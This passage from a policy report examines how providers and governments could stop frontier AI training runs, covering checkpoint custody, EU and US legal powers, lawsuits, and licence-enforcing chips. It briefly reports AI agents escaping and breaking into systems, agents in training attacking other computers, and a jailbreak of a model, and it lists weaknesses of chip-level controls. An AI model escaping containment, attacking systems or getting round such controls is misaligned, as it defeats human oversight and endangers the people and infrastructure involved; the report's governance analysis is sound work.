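A checkpoint takes minutes to move over a fast link, but other data could take far longer. SpaceX describes the storage at its sites as "exabyte-scale", and one exabyte is a million terabytes. If Anthropic had stored one exabyte there, moving it over a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take about 231 days. Moving it all in 90 days would require more than a terabit per second, so Anthropic would have to add links, start early or leave behind data it could recreate.

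Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the agreements, but that doesn't remove copies from someone else's machines. If a developer encrypts the weights and holds the only key, it can make any stored copies unreadable by destroying the key. That wouldn't help if the operator had copied the weights from a chip's memory while the model was running. The developer should also test the copies at the new site before deleting anything.

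Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Anthropic has other suppliers, but most of their chips are already in use. In the earlier example, renting 200,000 chips for inference let a developer train on 600,000 of its own. If it lost the rented chips and wanted to keep serving every customer, it would have to move 200,000 of its own chips from training to inference. A training run that never used the rented chips would then take about 50% longer.

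A 90-day exit period is reasonable for ending a commercial relationship, but it is a poor way to stop a dangerous training run because the developer could train for most of that time and then take the model to its next supplier. A provider that wanted to stop the run would have to suspend the job first and decide what happens to the data afterwards. An independent body could hold the encrypted checkpoint until the dispute was settled, but this would only work if the developer hadn't already saved a copy elsewhere.

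## How governments could cut off a training run

A compute provider can stop only the work on its own machines. A government could order a developer to stop everywhere, but in early December 2026 no law in the United States or the EU clearly let an official halt a training run in progress. Existing powers mostly apply to chip sales, overseas providers' services or the release of finished models.

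| Power | What it can reach | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on chips | Chip sales, and overseas providers' services to companies from restricted countries | In force, with a licence deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing services |
| US export controls on a model | Foreign nationals' access to the model | One order, against Anthropic, lifted after 18 days |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | A model's release in the EU, and how its developer manages risk | Requests for information, but no reported order to withdraw a model |
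| Court injunction | A company's conduct, including training | Several requests, none reported as granted |

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act against developers of general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can ask a developer to meet its ordinary duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.

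The law calls these "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Before making a request, the Commission can talk to the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

A developer whose model is withdrawn from the EU market can still train the next one on a cluster in Texas. If the developer uses a model only internally, there may be nothing to withdraw. Article 93 doesn't mention training, though the Commission might argue that pausing a run is a way of reducing risk.

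It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could act only after an escape. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing them, which suggests that some duties apply earlier.

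The European Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. It had already sent each company two requests for information and received their replies.

These powers are unlikely to stop a training run quickly in an emergency. The closest precedent Christoph cites is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The unit that supervises the riskiest models is also small. One report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

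### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department letter that barred all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

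The order restricted access to two finished models, Fable and Mythos, but did not remove any compute. Anthropic kept its other models and could use the machines that had been running those two for something else, including training.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its largest compute providers. A supplier can therefore help bring about a government order even if its contract doesn't let it cut the customer off.

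The government relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again and readmitting Anthropic's foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company promised the government access to models before release.

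The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, although its letter covered every foreign national. US law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

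Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay compares this with software. Skilled programmers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country doesn't cover that version. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

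Rozenshtein considers export controls a better fit for the weights themselves. An order limited to weights would not affect ordinary users, but it would deny access to employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. If the government applied such an order to a model in training, it could slow the run by removing some of the people who work on it, though the chips could keep running.

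### Lawsuits against frontier development

Some plaintiffs are asking courts to stop development directly. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* identifies the plaintiffs as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative.

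The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which they say prohibits business practices that endanger public health, safety and property. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, citing past break-ins by AI agents and company executives' warnings about catastrophe. Their press release, published by Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, calls for a freeze on developing the most advanced systems. The suit doesn't ask the companies to shut down existing products, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

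No ruling had been reported by early December, so the companies could continue training. The plaintiffs will have to persuade a judge that a general law on business practices can justify stopping work on models that don't exist yet. The judge would also have to define an "advanced" model precisely enough for the companies to know which jobs to cancel.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a similar request on 28 September, when he asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safeguards (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). That request was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure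 that they share human values.

An injunction would apply to the developer, so moving a run to another compute provider wouldn't avoid it. But Florida's request covers only OpenAI, so OpenAI's rivals could keep training. OpenAI has argued for rules that apply to the whole industry.

### California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring developers and providers to be able to stop a run. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a way to promptly shut down the run and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

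Companies operating large clusters would have had a separate duty to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using if that customer rented enough compute to train a covered model. This duty had the same cluster threshold as Biden's order, so it also would not have covered any of the three sites in the earlier example of a model made in stages. The developer's own duty would still have covered the training at every site.

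SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their training runs, but it would not have given any official the power to shut one down directly. The attorney general could have sued a company that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but drops the shutdown duties.

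### Licensed training and a pause mechanism

Some researchers propose requiring developers to get permission before starting a large run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests phasing this in. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, then submit evidence that each run was acceptably safe. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve a run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

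Developers would have a reason to cooperate, because a company that refused oversight could not acquire enough chips for a frontier run. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on how large data centres were using their chips, and the government would halt any run that broke the rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", a metaphor for a set of measures that would together prevent training runs above a compute limit. A global registry would track chips and their users, governments would restrict chip production and exports, and the chips would enforce limits on computation. Clusters that exceeded the limit could shut down automatically or on a remote command.

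Choosing the limit would be difficult. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as one possible starting point, but training Grok 4 took roughly 50 times that much in 2025. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, for example by lowering it when a new model matched an older one's abilities with less compute.

The paper acknowledges that some of the technology isn't ready, and it doesn't assume that governments have the will to build such a system. It is therefore better read as a list of what a global pause would need than as evidence that one is feasible soon.

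### Chips that need a renewable licence

A chip could also enforce a pause by refusing to work without a current licence. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small security circuits on each chip control parts of the processor it needs to run. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. **Issue.** The chip generates a random number, which its operator sends to a licensing authority. If the authority approves, it returns a digitally signed licence that contains the number and a computing allowance.
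2. **Check.** The security circuits check the signature using a public key built permanently into the chip. They also check the random number, so the operator can't reuse an old licence or one meant for another chip.
3. **Expiry.** The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the circuits block the processor.
4. **Refusal.** To stop the chip, the authority declines to issue the next licence. It doesn't have to send the chip a command, so unplugging the network cable wouldn't keep the chip running.

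The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, because the operator can deliver each licence as a file. But a refusal to renew takes effect only after the current allowance runs out. Suppose a licence lets a chip as fast as an H100 do a week's work at full speed, or about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the allowance would last two and a half weeks. If the authority decided to stop a cluster of 100,000 such chips just after renewing their licences, the cluster could still do 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, six times the EU's training threshold.

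If each allowance covered one hour at full speed, the same cluster could do only about 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after a refusal, over about two and a half hours. However, a longer outage at the licensing authority would stop every chip running at the same rate, including those serving customers.

Nobody has built a working prototype. Even if development started now, enough data centres would not have the new chips until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to the timetable Ansari cites. Chips made before then could keep working without a licence. Chip production may also be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to persuade every manufacturer to include the feature.

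Each design also has security problems.

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small circuits across the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them | They are physically exposed, with no single protective enclosure |
| One separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Easier to protect | A single point of failure that might slow the chip |
| Existing operation counters with a licence limit | Cheapest to build | Software can reach the counters, which engineers designed for finding faults |

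The authority's signing key would be another target. A thief could use it to issue licences to anyone, and the authority couldn't replace the matching public key in chips already in use. The authority could divide the key among several organisations, so that a thief would have to steal from more than one of them.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. Inspectors could then look for damage, much as nuclear inspectors check seals. That would help with a data centre they can visit, but not with smuggled chips whose location they don't know.

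### What an effective order would have to cover

An order aimed at a single provider could fail even if the provider obeyed it immediately. In the earlier three-site example, the developer pretrained a model on 40,000 H100s of its own and rented 30,000 from Provider B for reinforcement learning. If a government ordered Provider B to stop the job on its first day, the developer could move the work to its own site, provided it had finished pretraining and had a checkpoint stored elsewhere. The job would take 30 days there instead of 40 at Provider B, because the developer's site has more chips. The order would delay the developer's other work on those chips but not the targeted model.

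The order would therefore need to apply to the developer, its subsidiaries and anyone training on its behalf, at every site. Separate orders to providers could be a backup if the developer refused. They would need to name the customer and prohibit both new and existing rentals.

Checkpoints are harder to control because a developer that expected an order could send copies abroad within minutes. A government could order the developer to delete all its checkpoints, but that would destroy evidence, and the developer couldn't recover months of work if the order later proved mistaken. A safer option would be for a court or an independent auditor to hold the only key to the encrypted checkpoints, as in a dispute with a provider. An auditor could check storage and network logs for other copies, but couldn't be certain of finding all of them.

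A government order to stop a training run would have to specify whether the developer could still use the model, and for what. An unfinished model can be dangerous if someone runs a copy, which takes only a small group of chips. And if agents in a reinforcement-learning job had started attacking other computers, stopping only the updates to the weights would leave the agents running.

The developer might then look for other chips. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to five companies, which a government could notify quickly. But notifying them wouldn't reach chips held by SpaceX, the specialist cloud companies or the developer itself. US export controls wouldn't close this gap within the United States, so the government would need a court order or a new law.

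### Speed against the risk of error and abuse

Supporters of giving governments the power to stop training can argue that orders are fast and enforceable. The June order took effect within hours, whereas Florida's request for an injunction had been pending for more than six weeks by mid-November. Unlike SpaceX, a government doesn't depend on a dangerous developer for a third of its revenue. An order can also apply to companies that wouldn't pause voluntarily.

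But a government can also act quickly on bad information. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak before it had to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people. A mistaken pause in training would do less harm to the public, because the run could resume from a checkpoint, but it could still be expensive. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 18 days at $11 per chip-hour would cost about $475 million. The developer could avoid some of that cost by using the chips for other work.

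A government would be less likely to cut off a training run by mistake if it could act only on clear violations. A regulator can fairly easily establish that a developer started a run above the threshold without notifying anyone, or ignored an order to contain an escaped agent. Proving that an unfinished model will be too dangerous is much harder. However, this limit would leave the government unable to stop a dangerous run whose developer had followed every rule. A separate emergency power could cover such runs if independent evaluators had to confirm the danger first.

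Stopping a training run could also cut off customers who depend on the same cluster. A cluster might use 30,000 chips for training and 70,000 to serve the public. If the developer cancels the run through its scheduler, only the 30,000 training chips stop, but if the provider cuts the power or the authority refuses licences for the whole site, all 100,000 stop. The June order even shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

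A government could instead impose limits in stages. It could order the developer to cancel the job, send an inspector to confirm that it had stopped, and cut off the whole site only if the developer disobeyed. Hospitals and other essential users could keep access, much as the government readmitted organisations that defend critical infrastructure before it lifted the June controls. This approach suits a developer willing to obey, but the government may have to accept more disruption if the developer might use the extra time to copy the model.

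A government could also use the power to stop one company's models to punish that company for political reasons. Just Security found it unclear why the June order singled out Anthropic. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but the government's letter was secret, so outsiders had little evidence to judge by.

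The order also came soon after an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's voluntary testing framework has since become a licensing system in practice. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace this improvisation with a law that sets standards and a procedure. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

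Court review would be an important part of that process, but it has to be fast. The government lifted the June order a week after Legion Legaltech sued, so an ordinary case could easily have outlasted the dispute. A law could let an order take effect immediately and expire after a week unless a judge confirmed it. The judge would need to see the evidence, in private if necessary, and be able to consult a technical expert who works for neither the government nor a competitor.

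An order that applies in only one country may also drive business abroad. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the June order would discourage customers from relying on American AI. Customers can switch to a foreign model within days, but a developer would struggle to move a frontier run that quickly. A long ban would give the developer time to find chips abroad and foreign competitors time to catch up, which could make a government reluctant to use the power.

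Belfield proposes an international agreement under which an agency would check that each country was supervising its frontier developers. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. The small number of suppliers makes this more plausible. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

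Belfield concedes that such institutions could take years or decades to build, and that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for them. Countries would also need a way to detect cheating. Ansari found that the tools a treaty would need most, including chips that count their operations or enforce a licence, are the furthest from ready. Until those tools exist, an agreement would have to rely on inspections, chip registries and the developers' own records.
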